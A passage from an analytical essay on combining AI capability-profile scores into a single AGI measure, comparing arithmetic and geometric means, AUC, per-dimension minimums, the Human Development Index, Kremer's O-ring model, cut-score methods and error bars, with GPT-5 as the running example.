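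For GPT-5, this small number has a large effect. On the same scale, the product of the nine scores other than memory storage is about 0.00726, and its tenth root is 0.611. If ε is the value for storage, the geometric mean is

0.611 × ε^(1/10)

Raising ε from 0.000001 to 0.01 raises the second factor from 0.25 to 0.63 and the geometric mean from 15 percent to 39 percent. The table shows how the three summaries change with the value for storage when the other nine scores stay the same.

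| Value for memory storage (0 to 1) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.000001 | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 57 | 31 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 54 | 54 |

The first four rows all describe a system with no appreciable long-term memory. The published results don't show which row is right, because Hendrycks and colleagues award points in whole numbers and describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on storage. A model that remembers one conversation in a thousand and a model that remembers none would both get 0. The geometric mean therefore varies between 0 and 39 because of differences in memory that are too small for the test to measure.

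The geometric mean also depends on the units. Fourati's formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but his figure of 16 percent is right only if the small number, 0.000001, is applied to scores between 0 and 1. Applied to scores out of 100, it would have given 10 percent. His text describes GPT-5's geometric mean as close to zero. The units and the small number don't affect the arithmetic mean. The AUC changes less than the geometric mean, but it still rises by 13 points between the second and fourth rows for a difference in memory that no user would notice.

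One could avoid the problem by estimating abilities with a method that never produces an exact zero. A model that passes no memory tests would get a low estimate with a wide margin of error, which would carry through to the composite. The composite would still be imprecise, but readers could see how uncertain it is.

### What a little memory would add

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a rise in its memory storage score from 0 to 30. On the current profile, this raises the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60, the geometric mean from 15 to 54, and the AUC from 23 to 54.

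A big reward for fixing the worst weakness seems right in principle, because a system that remembers a third of what it should is much more useful than one that remembers nothing. But most of the reward comes from the first improvement. The first point out of 10 for storage raises the geometric mean to 49, and the next two points together add only 5 more. A developer who wanted a better AUC would do best to get one point on every dimension where its model had none and leave the rest alone.

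Under the geometric mean, a tiny gain in a score near zero can offset a huge loss elsewhere. Raising the storage score from 0.000001 to 0.1 multiplies it by 100,000. Because the geometric mean depends only on the product of the scores, cutting mathematics by the same factor, from 100 percent to 0.001 percent, would cancel the gain. A version of GPT-5 that gained one point for memory and lost almost all its mathematics would therefore have the same geometric mean as the original. Its arithmetic mean would fall from 57 to 48, which is the more sensible result in this case.

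### Averages inside a dimension

Each of the ten scores is itself a sum of smaller ones, and the same concealment can happen there. GPT-5's 70 percent for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation. Fourati recalculates it as a geometric mean with the original weights:

1^0.2 × 0.5^0.4 × 1^0.2 × 1^0.1 × 0.000001^0.1 = 0.19

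With the original weights, reasoning falls from 70 percent to 19 percent, hearing from 60 percent to 1.4 percent, and vision from 40 percent to 1.1 percent. With equal weights for the five parts, reasoning would fall to 5 percent.

Fourati concludes that the published scores are inflated and that even an AUC of 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. The arithmetic doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Nearly all the fall in the reasoning score comes from adaptation, which is worth only 1 of the 100 points in the total. If GPT-5 had passed adaptation, its weighted geometric mean for reasoning would have been 76 instead of 19. Induction is a much broader ability with four times the weight, but GPT-5's half marks on it lower the mean only from 100 to 76.

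Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean both within and between dimensions gives GPT-5 a score of about 1 percent. The result also depends on how finely the dimensions are divided. If a vision test has two parts and the model passes only one, reporting them together gives a score of 50, while reporting them separately gives scores of 100 and zero. The arithmetic mean is the same either way if the weights are unchanged, but the geometric mean collapses when the parts are reported separately.

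Letting a high score offset a low one is easier to defend within a dimension than between dimensions, at least when the dimension's parts measure the same thing. For example, two tests of induction each contain some error, and averaging them reduces it. Offsetting is harder to defend when the parts are as different as describing a photograph and generating a video.

An overall score can also make a model look stable when its scores on single questions change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median change in the overall score was less than one percentage point. The score on a single question typically changed by nearly seven points, but the gains and losses canceled out.

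### Fourati's comparison with other benchmarks

To support the AUC, Fourati compares it with scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18 and 10 percent of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. He finds these scores much closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. For GPT-4 he uses a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which the model scored about 6 percent, compared with its AUC of 7.

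The resemblance did not last. GPT-5.5 later solved 85 percent of these puzzles, but raising GPT-5's reasoning score to full marks, with no other changes, would only increase its AUC from 23 to 24. Even a system with full marks on nine dimensions and zero for memory storage would have an AUC of only 38. For its AUC to match its puzzle score, GPT-5.5 would need to have acquired a long-term memory and improved on almost every other dimension.

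Fourati's second example shows the same mismatch. He applies the method to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro gets an AUC of 67 percent, but it solved only 31 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17 benchmarks. A low score on a puzzle benchmark could not have been good evidence for the AUC anyway, because the puzzles test reasoning and most of the penalty in GPT-5's AUC comes from memory.

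The second example is also more useful because none of the 17 scores is zero, so the results don't depend on a replacement value. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic mean is 72, not far above its AUC, since its lowest score is 23. For the two models below, however, which one is ahead depends on the choice of mean.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Score on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58 | 40 | 3.5 |
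| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 42 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.1 would lead on both means without ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. The geometric mean emphasizes GPT-5.1's weakness on this test, which should matter to a customer who wants an assistant to operate software but not to one who wants help with written work. No generalized mean or choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5.

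### Finding out how abilities combine

Whether abilities compensate for each other is partly a question of fact, and researchers could investigate it by looking at how systems do on tasks that require several abilities at once. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, build a model of this kind. They rate how much each test question demands of each ability, following the method of the demand scales. For each ability the question requires, they calculate a margin m, which is the system's ability minus the demand. They then combine the K margins into one number:

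z = α − (1/τ) × ln[ (e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K ]

The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and α sets the general level of difficulty. The parameter τ works much like p in the generalized mean. When τ is close to 0, z depends on the average margin, so a large margin in one ability can fully offset a small margin in another, but when τ is very large, z depends only on the smallest margin.

If a question requires two abilities and α is 0, a system that exceeds the demand on one by 3 and falls short on the other by 3 has a 50 percent chance of success with full compensation. Its chance is 9 percent at τ = 1, and 5 percent if only the smallest margin counts. The formula leaves out abilities the question doesn't require, so a system without memory isn't penalized on a task that doesn't use memory. None of the means of a whole profile distinguish the abilities a task requires from those it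 doesn't.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a simulation. They simulated 20 agents with known abilities, generated answers for them, and checked how well the method could estimate those abilities from the answers. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 with full compensation and 0.84 at τ = 1. But they used the same rule to generate the answers as to analyze them, so the result shows which rule makes abilities easiest to estimate and does not show which rule real systems follow. They acknowledge this and leave the test on real tasks for later work. That test would be worth doing because it could replace much of the argument about exponents with data.

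A system's suitability for a type of work is rated with a weighted geometric mean, which is the power mean with p = 0. The choice of p = 0 is described as an assumption about the decision, not a property of the measurements. The weights come from a survey of 410 employees, who picked the five most essential abilities for each of their main activities and divided 100 points among them. An ability that nobody picked gets no weight, so a score of zero on it wouldn't affect the rating.

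They prefer the geometric mean because their model estimates the logarithm of each ability. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean of the abilities. The same calculation is therefore an arithmetic mean on the log scale and a geometric mean on the original scale, so calling a rule compensatory isn't very informative unless the scale is specified.

The scale makes a large difference in their results. Averaged over the six systems they tested, the logarithm was 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts) and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). These convert back to about 268 and 1.3. With equal weights for all eight abilities, the geometric mean of the converted values is 20 and the arithmetic mean is 58, with semantic memory alone contributing more than half of the 58.

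### The Human Development Index

Economists had a similar argument about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries. The HDI combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. It was the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010, when UNDP switched to the geometric mean (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean treated the three as perfect substitutes, so enough income could make up for any amount of shorter lives or less schooling. UNDP's *Technical Notes* for 2025 still use the geometric mean.

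Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw but thought the switch to the geometric mean had created new ones. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed only by a factor of 460. The switch had lowered the implied value of a year of life for all but eight of 169 countries.

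This happens for the same reason that GPT-5's first point for memory counts for so much. A country might have an index of 0.40 for life expectancy and 0.01 for income. If its income index doubles to 0.02, its life expectancy index can fall by half without changing the geometric mean. According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the current life expectancy scale runs from 20 to 85 years and the income scale from $100 to $75,000. UNDP converts income to an index using logarithms. On those scales, the country has gained about $7 per person and lost 13 years of life expectancy, from 46 to 33. Under the arithmetic mean, the $7 would offset a loss of less than eight months.

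UNDP adopted the geometric mean to limit how far higher income could offset lower life expectancy, but in very poor countries it reduced the income gain needed to offset a lost year of life. The geometric mean is most sensitive to the lowest-scoring dimension, which in those countries is income. An evaluator who uses it for AI should expect the same effect. GPT-5's combined score will be most sensitive to memory storage because storage scores zero, whether or not it is the ability that matters most.

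Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, replied that it was a mistake to calculate such prices from the HDI at all. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that one cannot consistently object to perfect substitution and call the trade-offs irrelevant, since substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He seems right, and his point applies equally to Fourati's measure. Anyone who rejects the arithmetic mean because of the exchange rate it implies should be willing to examine the exchange rates its replacement implies.

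Ravallion preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which also limits substitution. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that this index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. He also showed how to construct an index without the assumptions that cause either problem. Economists took years to reach this result with three dimensions, which they can all measure in years or dollars.

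UNDP also kept an arithmetic mean for the education index, which averages the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that today's children can expect. Many poor countries have adults with little schooling but are trying hard to get every child into school, and UNDP considers it right for the children's expected schooling to make up for the adults' lack of it. It is reasonable for AI profiles, too, to let high scores offset low ones more within a dimension than between dimensions.

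### Atari games and a dementia test

AI researchers first met this problem in scoring video games. A standard benchmark has 57 Atari 2600 games. Researchers convert each result to a scale on which random play is 0 and a human tester's score is 100, then report the mean or median over all the games. Since an agent can score many thousands on a game that suits it, its mean can be high even if it can't play some of the others. MuZero, a DeepMind program, had a very high mean but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before any reward.

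In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, although its mean score, the usual measure, was lower than MuZero's. Its developers therefore also reported a mean that capped each game's score at 100, so a program could reach 100 only by matching the human tester on every game. The AGI score has the same kind of cap. The cap prevents performance above 100 from offsetting a low score elsewhere, but below 100, a higher score in one area can still offset a lower score in another.

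The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to screen for early dementia, shows how a total can hide a failure even when no score is superhuman. The test has 30 points, and doctors usually regard 26 or more as normal. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave it to several leading language models in a study published in the BMJ in December 2024. GPT-4o scored 26, but all the models did badly on the visuospatial and executive tasks, which include drawing a clock face and connecting numbers and letters in order. These tasks are worth 5 points, so a patient can lose four of them and still score 26.

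## Setting a minimum for each dimension

To catch the patient who scores 26 on the dementia test but fails most of the visuospatial and executive tasks, a doctor could also require a minimum score on those tasks, such as 3 of the 5 points. Naming animals correctly would then no longer make up for failing to draw a clock. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum on every dimension, and a system passes only if it reaches all of them. If each minimum is 50, the imaginary system that scores 72 on every dimension passes, while the one that also averages 72 but can't store new information fails.

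Under this rule, a system that scores below the minimum on any one dimension fails overall, however well it scores on the rest. Justifying the rule requires showing that a serious weakness in any one ability negates the others.

### The bottleneck argument

Many tasks need several abilities at once. A lawyer negotiating a contract over several weeks has to understand the text, work out what the other side wants, and remember what both sides have conceded. If none of these abilities can substitute for another, the weakest one limits the result. A generally intelligent system should handle nearly everything an educated adult can, and each ability is needed for some ordinary tasks. The system therefore needs enough of every ability, no matter how strong it is in the others.

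Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument by comparing a mind to an engine. Overall intelligence is the horsepower, and a defective part limits it however well the other parts are tuned. The comparison fits badly with their own AGI score, in which high scores on some dimensions can offset low scores on others. The two agree only at a score of 100, which requires full marks on every dimension.

An economic model makes the idea more precise. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model, making a product takes n tasks, and q is the share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done a task. A q of 0.95 may mean that the worker ruins the product 5 percent of the time, or that the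 worker always takes 5 percent off its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

E(y) = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. More workers can't replace a good one within this chain. Two mediocre chefs, in one of Kremer's examples, don't add up to a good chef.

| Quality of ten tasks | Average quality | Share of full value produced |
|---|---|---|
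| 0.95 on all ten | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 on all ten | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 on nine, 0.50 on one | 0.905 | 0.32 |
| 1 on nine, 0 on one | 0.90 | 0 |

The firm in the third row has a slightly higher average than the firm in the second but produces less, and the firm in the last row produces nothing.

The model supports a penalty for weakness but doesn't by itself set a minimum, since a firm with one poor worker can still raise its output by improving the others. A minimum follows once somebody fixes the result they need. Suppose a customer needs a ten-step job to succeed 80 percent of the time. No q can exceed 1, so the product of all ten can't exceed the smallest of them, and every step needs a q of at least 0.8. But ten steps at 0.8 all succeed only 11 percent of the time, and if the steps are equally reliable, each needs about 0.98. The customer therefore has reason to ask for both a minimum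 on each step and a high level overall.

Kremer also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. A single AI system that does every step may fail at several steps on the same difficult cases. If its failures overlap completely, the job succeeds only as often as the weakest step does, which is still better than the product of the steps' success rates.

The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that a general system needs every ability. Each ability may have tasks that require it, but the number of such tasks varies widely. Almost any job that lasts for weeks requires forming new memories, while few jobs require hearing which note in a tune is wrong. If a missing ability ruled out one task in a hundred, a system without it would still be very general. The argument justifies minimums for widely needed abilities, and researchers have to find out which abilities those are.

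### Evidence from language models

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a weak ability limits language models in practice. It covered seven abilities, including reasoning, coding, image recognition and tool use, and seven common pairs of them. Annotators wrote 100 prompts for each ability and each pair. For example, a prompt for tool use and reasoning might ask how rainfall in Tokyo has changed over ten years, which requires a model to look up the data and then analyze it.

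The researchers obtained 58 scores on pairs of abilities across 17 models. In 38 cases, the model scored lower on the pair than on either ability alone. In the other 20, its score on the pair fell between its two individual scores, but closer to the lower one.

These results roughly fit the bottleneck argument. If every prompt required both abilities, and the prompts were equally difficult, no score on a pair should exceed the score on the weaker ability, but a third of them did. Some prompts may have let a model use its stronger ability to compensate for the weaker one. The 38 low scores could also reflect a difference in difficulty. The annotators aimed for the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts in every set, but a hard prompt that combines two skills may be harder than a hard prompt that tests one.

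A further experiment is more convincing because the researchers used special instructions to improve the models' abilities one at a time, instead of comparing different prompts. Improving the weaker ability of a pair substantially raised the score on the pair, while changing the stronger one often made little difference. The models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the sizes of these effects describe only older models. It is not known whether the pattern holds for their successors, but the same method could test this.

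A system may also have every ability separately but be unable to use them together. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put ten of them into one prompt. It reports substantial drops in accuracy for all the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and similar drops on all but two of the other datasets. The two exceptions required little reasoning. The selection could explain part of the drops, since a model that gets a question right 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of answering it correctly three times in a row. The experiment also combined questions rather than abilities. Still, it gives an evaluator reason to doubt that a system which passes ten minimums one at a time can use the ten abilities together.

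### Minimums in the DeepMind proposals

Burnell and colleagues publish no pass mark for AGI, but they count a result below the human median on any one faculty as a significant weakness, whatever the other scores. Of their two better kinds of profile, one requires at least the median on all ten faculties and the other requires at least the 99th percentile.

They write that a system lagging behind people on one faculty would clearly not match the generality of human intelligence. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly where people interact in complicated ways. Both expectations still need testing.

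The median is also an odd threshold for identifying serious weakness. Half the people in the sample score below it on any given faculty, and most of them manage well. A system at the 45th percentile in attention is unlikely to have a problem that a user would notice, but a median threshold would group it with a system at the 1st percentile.

Morris and colleagues measure a system's progress toward AGI by its lowest level of general capability, which they call the floor. On the Levels of AGI scale, a system that is "expert" at nine things and "emerging" at the tenth would count as "emerging". They think such a system is less likely to have large effects on society, because even a system with excellent mathematical reasoning probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have them.

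They also expect the floor to matter for safety. An attack with a biological weapon requires reasoning, planning and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may be an early sign that a system could carry out a complex plan. A very uneven system might still need people's help where it is weak, which would give them a chance to intervene.

However, Morris and colleagues don't treat a system's lowest score as a measure of its impact. A system could transform some sectors of the economy long before its lowest score reached the level of AGI, if it had high scores on the abilities those sectors need. A government that watched only the lowest score would miss this. The lowest score is a reasonable measure of how general a system is, but the rest of its profile is a better guide to what it will change first.

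### People who lack an ability

Some people lack an entire ability but are obviously intelligent. A blind professor would fail a minimum for vision. A person with severe amnesia may keep their language, knowledge and ability to reason, but would fail a minimum for memory storage. Requiring a minimum on every dimension would mean denying that either person has general intelligence, which looks absurd.

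A minimum for perception doesn't have to exclude blind people. They get much of the same information as sighted people, but through hearing and touch. An evaluator could therefore require adequate perception through at least one sense, and test spatial reasoning in a form that doesn't depend on sight. The minimum would then apply to the ability that the tasks require.

Amnesia is a harder case because no other ability can substitute for memory. It also closely resembles GPT-5's situation, since someone who becomes amnesic at 40 can still draw on decades of earlier learning, much as a language model draws on its training. If that person is still generally intelligent, it seems arbitrary to disqualify GPT-5 for scoring zero on storage.

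One can reply that we call the amnesic person intelligent because of how well they think, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult. A person who can't remember yesterday doesn't have that versatility. They usually need help to live from day to day and could not learn a new job. The objection does succeed against anyone who claims that a system below a minimum isn't intelligent. A minimum can support only the more modest claim that the system can't do the range of things most adults can.

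### Tools and human colleagues

A minimum on unaided ability would reject an AI system that falls short on its own but does the job with tools. Such a system might make up for poor memory with a file of notes, or for weak arithmetic with a calculator, just as people with poor eyesight wear glasses and aren't judged at work on their uncorrected vision.

The simplest answer is to apply the minimum to the whole system, including its tools, unless they are capability contortions that break down in longer use. The bottleneck argument still holds, because it concerns abilities that nothing else can replace. But a verdict then applies only to one particular setup, and a system may no longer pass if a tool is removed.

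A person can also fill the gap. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, better work by the machine also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the effect of automation on jobs depends on where the bottlenecks are, and indices that average the exposure of single tasks to automation will overstate job losses.

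A low score may be harmless in an assistant that works beside a person. For example, an accountant who remembers each client can use a system that doesn't remember them. Morris and colleagues suspect that very uneven systems will tend to complement human workers, while more even ones might replace them suddenly once they become cheap enough. A minimum on every dimension makes most sense for a system that will work alone.

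### Dimensions that machines may not need

The lists of dimensions come from research on people, and Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems. A conjunctive rule handles this possibility much worse than an average does, because a low score on one irrelevant dimension can make a system fail overall. In the AGI score, the same weakness can lower the total by at most 10 points out of 100.

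GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several of the speed tests depend on the model's slow handling of images and sound. A minimum of 5 for speed would fail GPT-5 even if it had a perfect score on everything else. That would be unreasonable for a system that writes legal briefs overnight, but not for one that drives a car.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by setting minimums only on dimensions where evidence shows that systems with low scores fail at tasks people care about, and that raising the score removes the failures. Zhong and colleagues' experiments with weaker and stronger abilities are a small example of how to get such evidence. Nobody has it yet for most of the ten dimensions, so an evaluator who sets ten minimums today is relying largely on theory.

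### How many people would pass

A minimum at the human median sounds modest, but few people would reach it on all ten dimensions. If the abilities were independent of one another, a person's chance would be the same as that of getting heads ten times in a row:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share of people who pass by scoring above the median on all ten. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human tests, 1 person in 11 passes. To see why, suppose each ability is the sum of a general part G, which is the same for all ten, and a part E specific to that ability, with all eleven quantities independent, normal and equally variable around zero. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.5. A person is above the median on an ability when E + G is above zero, which means E is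 greater than −G. The person therefore passes when −G is smaller than all ten values of E. Since −G and the ten values of E are independent and have the same distribution, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of passing is 1 in 11.

A system that scores exactly at the median on every faculty outperforms half the sample on each one, but only 1 person in 11 scores below it on all ten.

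Lower minimums change the picture considerably, as the following shares show. They rest on the same assumptions.

| Minimum on all ten dimensions | Share who pass if abilities are independent | Share who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | Practically nobody | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
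| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |

Even if the minimum for each dimension were set at the 5th percentile, a quarter of adults would fall below it on at least one. A test that most people fail is a poor definition of human-level intelligence, and calling a system subhuman for failing it would be misleading.

There is still a good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. Someone with a poor sense of direction can avoid becoming a taxi driver, and people cover for one another's weaknesses by dividing up the work. But a company may sell one AI system for hundreds of jobs, and the buyers may not know which of them depend on its weak point. A minimum chosen for this reason reflects what buyers need, and an evaluator shouldn't present it as the level of an ordinary person. For the claim that a system has the range of a typical adult, a minimum between the 5th and the 10th percentile is easier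 to defend than the median.

### How examiners choose a cut score

Examiners have long had to decide where to set a pass mark, or cut score. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the measurement researcher Cizek's definition of standard setting as following a rational set of rules that ends in a number. Cizek doesn't assume that there is a true cut score to discover. Examiners have to make a judgment, and a procedure lets them explain it and apply it consistently.

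The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, one of several in the Educational Testing Service's *Cut Scores Primer*. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone whose ability is only just sufficient. Each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of the judges' sums is the cut score. If three judges' sums are 11, 12 and 13 on a 20-question memory test, the cut score is 12.

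For an AI profile, the judges could imagine a person whose memory is just good enough for an ordinary office job. They have probably worked with someone like that, but they have little experience with machines whose memory is barely sufficient, and might guess badly which questions such a machine would get wrong. Since the claim concerns human abilities, the borderline person seems the better choice, but the judges should consider only tests that measure the same thing in people and machines.

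Estimating probabilities for an imaginary person is difficult even for experienced teachers. The borderline group method avoids this problem by using real people. Judges who know the test-takers pick out those they consider borderline, and the median score of that group becomes the cut score. The human sample that Burnell and colleagues want to collect would suit this method. An evaluator could find participants who only just cope with work that depends on memory, and use their median memory score as the minimum.

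ETS also lists normative information, which includes data on how candidates perform, among the issues to consider. Judges who set ten minimums separately may choose a sensible figure for each and still end up with a rule that most of the population would fail. They should see what share of people would pass all ten before they settle on any of them.

### Conjunctive, compensatory and mixed rules in education

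Universities face a similar choice when deciding whether a student may continue. They can require a pass in every course, an adequate average, or an adequate average with no mark below some lower limit. The last is a mixed rule, which licensing bodies have also tried. Ellett, Loup and Naik, in *Issues in the application of a conjunctive/compensatory standard-setting model*, describe how one state used such a rule to certify teachers based on assessments in their classrooms.

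*Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) compares rules for combining several tests by how accurate their decisions are. A student with at least 60 in every course also has an average of at least 60, but many students with that average have a lower mark in some course. Replacing a required average of 60 with a minimum of 60 in every course can therefore only turn passes into failures. Some of these students deserved to fail and others didn't, so the stricter rule produces fewer wrong passes and more wrong failures, and measurement error adds to the wrong failures. A rule that requires an average of 60 and no mark below 40 falls between the two in strictness.

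Which rule is better depends on whether a wrong pass or a wrong fail does more harm. A student who is wrongly failed loses a year, while a surgeon who is wrongly licensed can kill someone. An AI system that will answer questions under supervision is more like the student, since a wrong pass does limited damage. High minimums are easier to justify for a system that will run a company's accounts unsupervised, because a wrong pass would do more harm than a wrong fail.

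### A mixed rule applied to GPT-5

A mixed rule for the AGI score might require at least 3 out of 10 on every dimension and a total of at least 70. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has run an Angoff panel on these dimensions. The rule gives the following results.

| Profile | Total | Lowest score | Total of 70 or more | At least 3 on every dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | No | No |
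| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | No | No |
| GPT-5 with 3 for memory storage | 60 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 8 on nine dimensions, 0 for memory storage | 72 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 7.2 on every dimension | 72 | 7.2 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last system passes. The fourth would pass on its average alone, but it falls below a minimum. Minimums are not enough on their own either, because the third system, GPT-5 with a little added memory, would meet every one while still lacking 40 of the 100 points.

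GPT-4 and GPT-5 get the same verdict and have the same lowest score, although GPT-5 is far better. Fourati objects to using the lowest score because it changes only when the weakest dimension improves, which makes it too insensitive to track progress. Fourati is right that the lowest score is a poor measure of progress, but an evaluator can report both whether a system passes and how far it falls short of the minimums. GPT-4 was 13 points short in total, spread over five dimensions, while GPT-5 was 3 points short, all in memory storage. The total shortfall reflects this progress and, unlike an average, doesn't improve when a system gets even better at mathematics.

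Which dimensions a system fails depends on where the minimum is set. With a minimum of 3, GPT-5 fails only on storage. At 4 it also fails on speed, and at 5 it also fails on working memory, retrieval and vision. The result "failed five of ten dimensions" therefore depends as much on the choice of 5 as on GPT-5. However, GPT-5 would fail on storage at any minimum above zero, because it scored zero there.

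A very uneven system can still pass under the mixed rule. With full marks on six dimensions and 3 on the other four, its total is 72, and those four could be reasoning, working memory, memory storage and vision. Equal minimums, like equal weights, are a judgment about how much each dimension matters. If they seem too lenient, the evaluator can raise the minimum for the dimensions that most tasks need and leave it low, or drop it, for the rest.

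A system can also meet the minimum for a whole dimension despite a gap inside it. GPT-5 earned 4 points for vision, enough to meet a minimum of 3, but none for visual reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues think this weakness limits how well AI agents can operate complex software. All 6 of its points for hearing came from recognizing speech and from its own voice, and it earned none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling apart the sounds within words. The evaluator can set minimums for these narrower abilities too, but each one makes the rule harder for people to pass. If the correlation between every two abilities is 0.5, 1 person in n + 1 is above the median on all n of them, so with 40 narrow abilities only 1 person in 41 would be. A minimum for visual reasoning makes more sense than one for rhythm, because an assistant needs visual reasoning whenever it operates a computer by looking at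 the screen.

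## Allowing for error in profiles and pass decisions

An earlier edition of the AGI score gave GPT-5 a 5 for working memory, and the current one gives it a 4. If the minimum were 5, that one-point difference would turn a pass on this dimension into a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues publish their scores without margins of error, so nobody can tell whether a difference of one point is larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

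Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to quantify the uncertainty of every faculty score. They name three sources: the quality and variety of the tasks, construct validity, and the randomness of generative AI. A margin of error doesn't account for poor construct validity, since a test can measure the wrong ability very precisely. Evaluators can estimate most other errors from data.

| Source of error | How to estimate it |
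|---|---|
| Few questions | Calculate the standard error from the spread of results across questions |
| Variation between runs | Ask the same questions several times |
| Prompt wording | Ask them in several equivalent wordings |
| Disagreement between graders | Have several graders mark the same answers |
| Small human sample | Recalculate the baseline from random subsets of the participants |
| Unrepresentative human sample | Compare the participants with the population in age, education and so on |

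### Too few questions

If a system gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Suppose an AI system gets 35 of 50 questions right, or 70 percent. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to the score and calculating a 95 percent confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the interval runs from 57 to 83 percent. Halving the interval's width would take 200 questions.

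The formula treats the 50 questions as a random sample of all the similar questions an evaluator could have asked. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set. A cognitive profile describes abilities, so it needs generalized accuracy.

The usual interval is unreliable for short tests. If a system gets none of 50 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the system were certain to fail every future question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different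 formula, or a Bayesian interval. For a score of 0 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7 percent.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A memory test might ask ten questions about each of five conversations, and a system that lost one conversation would get all ten questions about it wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group of questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

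### Runs, prompts and graders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this error but leaves the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and averaging K runs multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

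(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two runs cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 42 percent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit using a set of programming problems and found that it was 23 percent for the model that gained most and 14 percent for the median model.

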